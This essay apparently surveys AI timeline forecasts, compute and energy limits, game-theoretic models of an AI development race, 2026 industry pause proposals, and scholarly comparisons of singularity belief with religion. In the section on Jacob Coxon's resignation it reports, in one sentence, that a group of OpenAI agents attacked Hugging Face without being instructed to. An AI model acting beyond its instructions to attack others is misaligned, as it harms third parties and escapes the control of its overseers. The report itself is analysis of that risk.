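Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast many believers and sceptics follow, once told the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. Early in 2026 he would still have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, Patel (2026) said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

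Patel's main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord had pointed out that AI was proving theorems but had not shown that it could ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replied that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want understanding, and they get little of it from a list of settled conjectures, but an AI company is satisfied with any method that makes training cheaper, even if nobody knows why it works. A machine that keeps combining known ideas should therefore do very well in AI research.

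Patel is right about what companies want, but a training recipe can take longer to check than a proof. A computer can verify a proof in minutes, while testing a recipe may require training a large model. The analogy with mathematics can't show how often a small experiment would be enough.

The economist Ege Erdil gives much later dates, though his have moved too. A 2025 podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that by late November 2026, Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, and he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the same chance above 50%. They agreed that the difference was not large, since even a one-in-five chance would call for a serious plan. Paul Christiano, who helped invent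 training AI on human feedback, also takes an early date seriously. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that, if nobody slows down, Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, polled in April and May 2026, is far more cautious. Assuming that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at some point this century, the median expert said this would happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) said 2047. The milestone is demanding, because falling short in a single occupation is enough to delay it. The panel also answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. Its members' record on AI should also lower confidence in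 late dates. In a 2022 tournament run by the same group, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%.

### Power, chips and money

All these trends come from a period in which companies multiplied their computing every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year for four more years, it would reach $10 trillion a year in late 2030, about a third of the present American economy.

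Growth in AI spending has to slow, and for this trend critics know roughly where the limit is. The economy can support at most two or three more years of growth at the recent rate. Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, expects total AI spending to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade and sees a danger in the debt that pays for it. If lenders lose confidence, growth could slow well before spending reaches that limit.

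Electricity and chip supply may limit growth sooner. Aschenbrenner imagined a single training cluster in 2030 that would draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. The International Energy Agency expects all the world's data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts, and his cluster would need almost 90% of that. Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, and new factories take years to build.

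If slower spending meant that computing grew by half each year instead of fourfold, the loss would fall by 2% a year instead of 7%, according to Kaplan's formula. The recent surge in progress also has a separate limit. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January figures, estimates current progress at tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and attributes the surge to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That training started as a tiny part of the budget. A company that devotes 1% of its computing to it can increase that amount a hundredfold without buying more chips, but it can do this only once. The post therefore predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027.

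Falling costs work against these limits. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering each question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy, for example, fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. The rate varies widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. Cheaper methods let companies do more with the chips they have. But researchers need computing power to discover those methods, so a chip shortage would probably slow this trend too.

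Physical limits thus make a slowdown in spending likely around the end of the decade. They do not rule out the earlier dates, since the automation of AI research by 2028 would come before money runs short. If it hasn't happened by about 2030, the trend lines of the past six years will no longer be a good guide.

### Forecasts that have failed

| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | Wrong |
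| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at MIT that extended the seven-month trend: a day's work at 50% reliability in early 2027 | Happened about a year early |
| Cotra, January 2026: a 24-hour horizon at the end of 2026 | Withdrawn in March as much too low |
| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than the smartest person within two years | Missed |
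| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed for the industry as a whole |
| Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*: had thought an eight-hour horizon plausible by August 2025 | About six months late |
| Aschenbrenner and AI 2027: automated AI researchers in 2027 | Still open |

Cautious forecasters have done worst on tasks with answers that a computer can check, where they were often wrong by years. METR's original trend, which many critics considered reckless, turned out to be too slow. Enthusiasts have been wrong when they named a date for AI to equal people in general, or assumed that a whole industry would change as fast as a laboratory. Greenblatt narrowly missed too, but he said in advance what very fast progress would look like on METR's scale and reported within months that it hadn't come.

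Erdil and Kokotajlo have made predictions for 2027 that will be easy to check. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

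## The argument that nobody can stop: race reasoning, 1993–2026

Most forecasts of a singularity by 2027 or 2030 assume that companies will keep building AI as fast as they can. People could decide to slow down, but many believers think they won't, because they expect anyone who holds back to lose to a rival. If this argument is sound, the singularity will arrive as soon as it is technically possible, whatever most people want.

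### From Vinge to the AI companies

Fisher and Severini trace the argument to Vinge's 1993 essay. Vinge had earlier argued on purely technological grounds that the singularity was inevitable, and in the essay he added people's desire to be first. The philosopher David Chalmers had described two mechanisms behind a singularity, an "intelligence explosion" and a "speed explosion". Fisher and Severini propose a third, the "competition explosion".

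The race argument took several forms online. In 1999, Yudkowsky planned to outrace nanotechnology, and to move the project abroad if American law obstructed it. Believers in a hard takeoff thought that whoever finished first might decide the world's future, so finishing second would be worth little. Accelerationists on X reduced the argument to "accelerate or die".

Heads of AI companies made similar claims. Altman wrote in 2021 that the coming progress was "unstoppable". In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, supported his claim by citing demand, production costs and the incentives of inventors and executives. Fisher and Severini object that he treats technology as a force with a fate of its own. They argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe it is. In a famous precedent, American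 physicists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared a German one, but Germany turned out to have been far from building one.

### One table, three games

Suppose two developers, A and B, can each race or hold back, for instance by waiting for safety tests before training a larger model. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
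|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | P, P |

If B holds back, A gains by racing when T is above 3. If B races, A gains by racing when P is above 0. The values of T and P therefore determine which game the developers are playing.

| Game | T | P | Example | Best choice for each developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Above 3 | Between 0 and 3 | T = 5, P = 1 | Race, whatever the other does |
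| Stag hunt | Below 3, but at least P | Above 0 | T = 2, P = 1 | Do the same as the other |
| Chicken | Above 3 | Below 0 | T = 5, P = −1 | Do the opposite of the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. Vinge's argument assumes that the race is like this.

In the stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but each is tempted to chase a hare. Mutual restraint is stable in this game, because a developer who breaks it sees its payoff drop from 3 to 2. But if both are already racing, neither wants to stop alone. In chicken, named after a contest between drivers who speed towards each other, the worst result is that both race. A driver wins by convincing the other that he can't turn. An executive who says publicly that nobody can stop may therefore be trying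 to make competitors give way.

Fisher and Severini's claim that belief creates the pressure fits the stag hunt best. With T = 2 and P = 1, a developer should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so, and constant talk of an unstoppable race could push that estimate below 50%. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer races whatever it expects its rival to do. Its belief about the prize for winning still matters, because T is above 3 only if it thinks that prize is great.

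### What a chance of catastrophe changes

An AI catastrophe would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser. Suppose that T would be 5 and P would be 1 if there were no risk of catastrophe, and that a catastrophe reduces each developer's payoff by 20, whoever causes it. Let c₁ be the chance of catastrophe if one developer races and c₂ the chance if both do, and suppose the chance is zero if neither does.

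Racing alone is now worth 5 − 20c₁. When the rival is racing anyway, a developer who holds back still faces the danger c₁, so only the extra danger, c₂ − c₁, counts against joining in. If holding back alone remains the zero point, then

T = 5 − 20c₁ and P = 1 − 20(c₂ − c₁)

| Danger if one races | Danger if both race | T | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 8% | 4 | 0.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
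| 5% | 15% | 4 | −1 | Chicken |
| 15% | 18% | 2 | 0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 15% | 25% | 2 | −1 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

Neither developer wants to be the only one racing if the chance of a catastrophe is above 10%. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 100 instead of 20, the threshold would be 2%.

The table also shows how people can believe AI is extremely dangerous and still build it. A company that would be racing alone has to weigh all of the danger. If it is sure its rivals will race anyway, it has to weigh only the danger it would add, and it may conclude that taking part makes little difference.

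A developer may even conclude that joining the race makes the world safer. Suppose each of two developers thinks its own AI would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and its rival's would carry 30%. If the rival races alone, the risk is 30%. If both race and are equally likely to win, it is 20%, so joining seems to reduce the risk. But both developers can reason this way, and they can't both be the more careful one. If the true risk is 20% for each, joining doesn't reduce it, and the hurry probably increases it.

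### Repetition, verification and communication

Developers who meet again with every new model can punish one another. Suppose each holds back until the other races, then races for good. If w is the chance that there will be another round, restraint pays in a prisoner's dilemma when

w ≥ (T − 3)/(T − P)

With T = 5 and P = 1, w must be at least 50%. If a single victory settled everything and T were 100, w would have to be 98%. The speed of takeoff therefore affects whether developers can cooperate, because a soft takeoff gives them many rounds, while in a hard takeoff one round may be the last. If both know which round is the last, they will race in it, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first.

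The same threshold applies to verification. If inspectors catch a side cheating early enough for its rival to race too, the cheating side gets P instead of T. Restraint is the better choice if the inspectors' chance of catching cheating in time is at least 50% in the first example and 98% in the second. Inspectors can therefore be quite unreliable unless the gain from cheating is enormous.

Promises alone achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma, since each side does best by breaking them. They help more in a stag hunt, where neither side wants to race alone. Even there, a developer that secretly plans to race gets a payoff of 2 instead of 1 if its rival believes its promise not to, so visible steps that require a sacrifice are more convincing than promises.

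### The more teams know, the greater the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first AI. Each team has a random ability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (certain disaster) and 1 (no danger). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. The number e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

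Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Each extra victory is worth es, the difference between winning safely and watching a rival do so. But the team also loses d in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses

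s = μ/(ne)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

If all the abilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how safe it can be. When the leader has a lead of Δ and chooses a safety level of s, the runner-up can win by choosing s − Δ. The runner-up prefers this to losing if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), so the leader has to keep s down to Δ/e. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

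| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Everyone knows every ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill (a small μ). Information about rivals can also increase it, which *Racing to the precipice* calls surprising. This happens because most leads are small, and a team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions.

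This result isn't an argument against safety inspections, because the teams in the model learn about abilities, not precautions. They also choose only once and can't make agreements. The result is a better argument against publishing rankings of hostile competitors who have no agreement to hold back.

### Is it really a race?

One response to the fear of a machine that would seize control of the world is to build a safer machine that seizes control first. Katja Grace, who surveyed AI researchers about their forecasts, thinks people often misdescribe this situation. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that trying to prevent such machines was an obvious alternative that at least deserved consideration. She showed that restraint is possible by pointing to technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning, but nobody expected cloning to bring the revenue or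 military power that they expect from AI.

In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, an essay for Time, Grace (2023) questioned the comparison of AI development to an arms race. She argued that one side can win an arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. She compared developers to people on thin ice with riches on the far bank. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one of them thinks he can sprint more carefully than another, Bob, who might sprint anyway.

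Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, answers the objection that the companies are plainly racing because they are going fast and say so. She argues that this behaviour doesn't show that speed serves even their own interests. She is right that behaviour alone can't identify the game, because developers may race in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken. But people act on the payoffs they think they face. An executive who puts the danger at 1% sees a T of 4.8 and will race even if Grace's view of the danger is correct. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change the game without a treaty.

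### Real rivals and hidden training runs

The best defence of race reasoning is that the competitors exist, unlike the future machine in Roko's basilisk. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead without stopping AI development.

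A single developer can also start a race. If each developer has an independent 90% chance of holding back, two developers will both hold back 81% of the time, but ten will all hold back only 35% of the time. Few companies can now afford the largest training runs. But if the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every 4.5 months, a run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $250 million in two years. An agreement among a handful of companies would then cover only some of the developers able to start a race.

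Verification is also hard. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of miles away, but a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a new model. Inspectors can count chips, but to find a better algorithm they would need access to the company's staff and code, which governments are reluctant to give a foreign power.

These are good reasons to doubt that one company or country can prevent a singularity by stopping alone. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, uses the race argument more broadly, to oppose an American slowdown. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks that people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more often than they demonstrate it. He asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long.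 He also asks why the United States would still control AI that was powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

Bauschard's questions lower the value of T, since a short lead in one kind of model may not bring much power. They do not show that China would hold back, so an American government still has to plan for the possibility that China won't.

### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

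In September 2026 several people at Anthropic described the race. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a series of posts on X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first.

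Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reproduces his posts, in which he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. According to *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), his colleague Samuel Marks blamed competitive pressure, which he called a "security dilemma". In international politics, a security dilemma arises when each side arms to protect itself and so frightens the other into arming.

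虎嗅网's *Anthropic研究员辞职，警告AI竞赛正“拿全人类的命下注”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma. That leads to different advice than calling it a security dilemma, which political scientists often model as a stag hunt, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, trust isn't enough, and someone has to punish cheating.

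Hubinger's own figure suggests a stag hunt. If a lone racer created a danger above 10%, T would be below 3 in the earlier example, and a company's loss from human extinction would surely be more than four times what it could gain by winning. Someone who believes this should be glad to hold back if rivals did. But his figure is a personal estimate, and colleagues or investors who think the danger is small may still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

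Anthropic's rules show how this reasoning affects policy. 虎嗅网 reports that the company promised in 2023 to pause training if the risks became too high. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would delay development only if it was in the lead and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new rule spares Anthropic from having to stop while others overtake it. But if every company adopted the rule and believed it was slightly behind, none would stop.

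Coxon did not think the race was inevitable. He urged researchers not to use "it's happening anyway" as a reason to keep their heads down, and he was optimistic about coordination. Earlier in the summer, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to, and he thought this warning had made agreements between American companies more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

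Many outsiders didn't trust any of it. Solnit (2026) reports in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people suspected a publicity stunt, since destructive power is exciting. Coxon's account is stronger evidence than a company's advertising because he left the industry. It is evidence of what his colleagues believed about the race, though they could still have been wrong about their competitors.

### Pauses and proposals

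Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now they could, and an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's;
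- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Evaluators of this kind would provide the verification that cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma requires, and Anthropic committed to admitting them without waiting for its rivals. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Musk also responded favourably. Both replies suggest these executives see some benefit in mutual restraint, although they could reply favourably without giving anything up.

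Karpf (2026) also rejects inevitability in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that regulation changes what companies find profitable. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down. The leading company gains most from an agreement that keeps everyone in their current position. That gives rivals a reason to examine the terms, but it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

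By the end of November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was proposing legislation. He still considered a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He described Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which competitors copy good practices. For instance, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety measure, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the measure. This rewards caution, which is another way to change the incentives in the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so induces others to do the same.

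Anthropic also took some steps alone. It had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

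The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimated what these measures would achieve. The figures below, from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one training run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all office work is |
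| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even a week would be a small fraction of the time lost on the training run. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. It may hurt sales but do little to slow progress.

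The delay contradicts the strongest form of the race argument, because a leading company held back without a promise that its rivals would do the same. It is much weaker evidence of whether any company would accept a year's delay.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It treats competition as a source of progress and choice, and as a protection against concentrated power. Downes (2026) quotes its two principles, which are that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is fair as long as companies can raise the limits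 themselves and decide which safeguards are sufficient, but the second principle would be a real constraint if an outside body made that decision.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had urged industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Perplexity is e raised to the power of a model's loss. A loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing between 20 equally likely words. A shared number would make an agreement easier to check. But loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, especially after reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a far more capable system.

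None of these measures binds China. In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but he estimates that the American lead is rarely longer than 6 to 12 months. The United States would therefore also need to slow China, through export controls or an agreement. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead, and that international coordination is therefore probably necessary.

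The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. In a stag hunt, this is the strategy of a player who makes the first sacrifice but keeps the option of racing. It depends on whether China's leaders see the danger the same way. The race argument usually assumes they don't. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but they would still need a way to verify what they tell each other.

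## Testing the comparison with religion, 2007–2026

Both people who want to race to build AI and people who want to pause its development often believe that it will soon end the world as they know it, and to many outsiders this sounds like religion. A member of the Extropians mailing list made the comparison in 1996 to complain about his fellow members. Scholars began making it about a decade later, and by 2026 it had become a standard criticism of the AI industry.

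Critics who compare belief in the singularity to religion may mean that stories about the singularity have the same structure as religious ones, that believers took that structure from Christianity, or that they hold the belief whatever happens. Reading believers' books can establish only the first claim. The second requires historical research, and the third requires evidence of what believers do.

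### Geraci on books about robots

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religious studies professor Robert Geraci (2008) found three elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: their writers felt alienated in the world, longed for God to establish a heavenly one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in it.

In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) matched these elements to popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Both writers complain that the body limits what people can learn and that what they have learned is lost when it dies. They expect evolution, instead of God, to bring a new world in which people live as software in machines or in cyberspace. They also expect to resurrect the dead by simulating them closely enough that the copy counts as the person.

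The parallels are real, but most of them come from four books by two men. Geraci notes that other authors fit the comparison less well. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. Some of the resemblance also comes from the subject matter. A patient waiting for a kidney transplant is also frustrated by a failing body and hopes for a better life with a new kidney, but that hope is not apocalyptic.

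Geraci also argues that pervasive Jewish and Christian beliefs caused the Western ideas about AI, and he contrasts the West with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power can reside in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests often held rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. Popular Japanese books on robotics don't promise an escape from the body. This shows that an advanced country can welcome robots without apocalyptic beliefs, but Japan also differs from the United States in its labour market, its popular fiction and much else. A better test would be whether, within one country, people raised as Christians are more likely to expect a singularity than equally technical people who weren't.

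### Kurzweil and Hal Lindsey

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil's ideas with contemporary American Christianity. He chose three bestselling evangelical authors, of whom Hal Lindsey gives by far the most detail. In *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), Lindsey and Carole Carlson argued that the generation that saw the rebirth of Israel would also see the end, "within 40 years or so of 1948". They predicted that Christ would lift believers into the sky, and that seven years of tribulation and then a thousand years of peace would follow. Finally, Christ would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth.

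Kurzweil also expects a sequence in which people upload their minds, superhuman intelligence arrives, and that intelligence turns the matter around it into a thinking substance that spreads until the whole universe is intelligent. Cole-Turner concludes that Kurzweil and Lindsey both expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that people can know in advance.

Lindsey believes God brings the changes about and people decide only whether to be among the saved, while Kurzweil believes people bring them about by building the technology. Cole-Turner warns against making too much of this difference, because in Kurzweil's account superhuman intelligence soon takes over the work. Cole-Turner describes this intelligence as a godlike mind that appears at the end of the process instead of the beginning.

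His other two authors fit the comparison much less well. The pastor Rick Warren thinks it futile to speculate about the timing of Christ's return, and Rob Bell expects people to help God renew this world. Kurzweil therefore resembles one kind of evangelical writer. Many singularity believers resemble Lindsey less than Kurzweil does. Vinge, for example, held that nobody can foresee what follows the singularity, and rejected the idea of stages that people can know in advance.

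### An insider's account

The sociologist James Hughes had run the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2005 he and Bostrom founded an institute for the movement's more left-wing thinkers. In the book chapter *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, Hughes (2008) compared hopes and fears about technology with the historical types of millennialism (his word for millenarianism). He argued that each type brings its own bias. Some lead people to overestimate or underestimate a danger, and others make them fatalistic or lead them to respond in the wrong way. He classed Yudkowsky's institute as "messianic" because a small group was trying to build a machine that would save everyone.

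*The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) traces the wish to remake the body and society from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* through the Enlightenment to the Extropians. On this account, the singularity has secular as well as religious origins. Hughes also thinks that most singularitarians have a "Left Behind" expectation, a reference to the novels about people who miss the Rapture. They assume that they and other well-connected technologists will merge with the machines, whatever happens to everyone else.

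Hughes gives no figures for this expectation, though he had surveyed the association's roughly 5,000 members. In 2007, more than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine intervention. About two-thirds called themselves atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, and a third had some religious or spiritual identity. Only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050.

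Hughes was also a party to the dispute he describes. He says libertarians and singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to take over the association's board and pushed out his side. He may be right that his opponents expected to leave everyone else behind, but the claim needs more evidence than his word.

### TESCREAL

The best-known recent version of the comparison is the acronym TESCREAL, which the philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced in 2023. They published their full argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists expect people to merge with technology and spread through the universe. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and longtermists make the far future a moral priority. Rationalism here means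 the community around LessWrong.

Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of beliefs drives the race for human-level AI and that it inherited the prejudices of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. As evidence, they trace connections between people, money and texts. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a eugenicist. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) describes later links. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got many people interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Several of Anthropic's founders and some of its first backers had ties to effective altruism.

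These links show that a small circle of writers and donors influenced the leading companies, but not that a typical engineer there holds all seven views. The link to eugenics is even weaker evidence of what people believe now. Hughes reports that almost all transhumanists defend the freedom to decide whether and how to have children, which the eugenicists wanted to take away.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the label is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. In a 2023 essay, Hughes and Eli Sennesh likened the attack to a conspiracy theory and complained that it left out left-wing futurists. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects that the bundle contains people who disagree about the main question, how much AI will change the world. Andreessen expects AI to change it about as much as the internet did, while many safety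 advocates expect AI either to kill everyone or to make them immortal.

Torres calls such quarrels "family disputes" and counts effective accelerationism as part of the bundle, although it began partly as mockery of effective altruism. Brennan partly agrees, saying, "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran". But if both agreement and bitter disagreement show membership, no observation could count against the theory. Gebru and Torres could fix this by naming in advance a decision that a company would make if it followed the bundle but not if it only wanted profit.

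Torres speaks partly from experience. They left the evangelical faith of their childhood, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now describe themselves as an "ardent apostate". Conservative Christians have since taken up the label for their own reasons. In the Catholic magazine article *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley’s New Faith*, Sammons (2026) calls the movement an ape of Catholicism.

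In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk”*, Ali had already criticised Geraci for analysing religion without race. Ali's paper and the TESCREAL paper both cover who gains power if people accept the stories, which a comparison of the stories leaves out.

### Becker and Bucar

Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, spends much of *More Everything Forever* (2025) asking whether the promised future is possible. According to Farrell's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (2026), the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, including perfect health and immortality. Becker argues that Mars is too cold, poisonous and irradiated to be a refuge, that exponential growth always ends, and that billionaires like these visions of the future because the visions make growing a business look like a moral duty.

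His approach is right, because a promise can fail for physical reasons whether or not it resembles a religious one. His claims about Mars and endless growth are well founded. But we can't infer from a limit on growth whether machines will outperform every scientist before they reach it.

The journalist John Horgan also argued about facts when he debated Kurzweil at a conference of believers in 2008. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls telling the audience that medicine had made little or no progress against cancer or schizophrenia. This was too strong for cancer, since the age-adjusted American death rate from the disease had been falling since 1991. But he was right that progress in computing doesn't guarantee progress in every other science.

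Bucar (2026), a scholar of religion, argues in the TIME article *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* that technology leaders' eschatologies are shaping AI out of public view. She defines an eschatology as a person's beliefs about where things are headed and what that requires of people now, so everyone has one. Her political examples are the socialist mayor Zohran Mamdani, who thinks people can build a better future with free childcare and buses, and Stephen Miller, who thinks the country can recover one it has lost through deportations.

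The definition is so broad that saying someone has an eschatology is no longer a criticism. Her complaint about decisions made in private still holds, because a few executives are acting on their picture of the future without asking the people who will live in it. That would be just as objectionable if the picture came from an economics textbook.

### What the origin of a belief can show

The blog essay "Rapture of the Nerds, Not" helped spread believers' standard reply to the comparison with religion. Hughes quotes a version from Wikipedia. In that version, the singularity resembles the Rapture in promising transcendence but differs in that people cause the event, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what they do, insiders get no privileges, nobody takes revenge on unbelievers, and the belief rests on evidence. Some of these points are weaker than others. The outcome is uncertain for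 Yudkowsky but hardly for Kurzweil, and the claim about evidence assumes what is in dispute.

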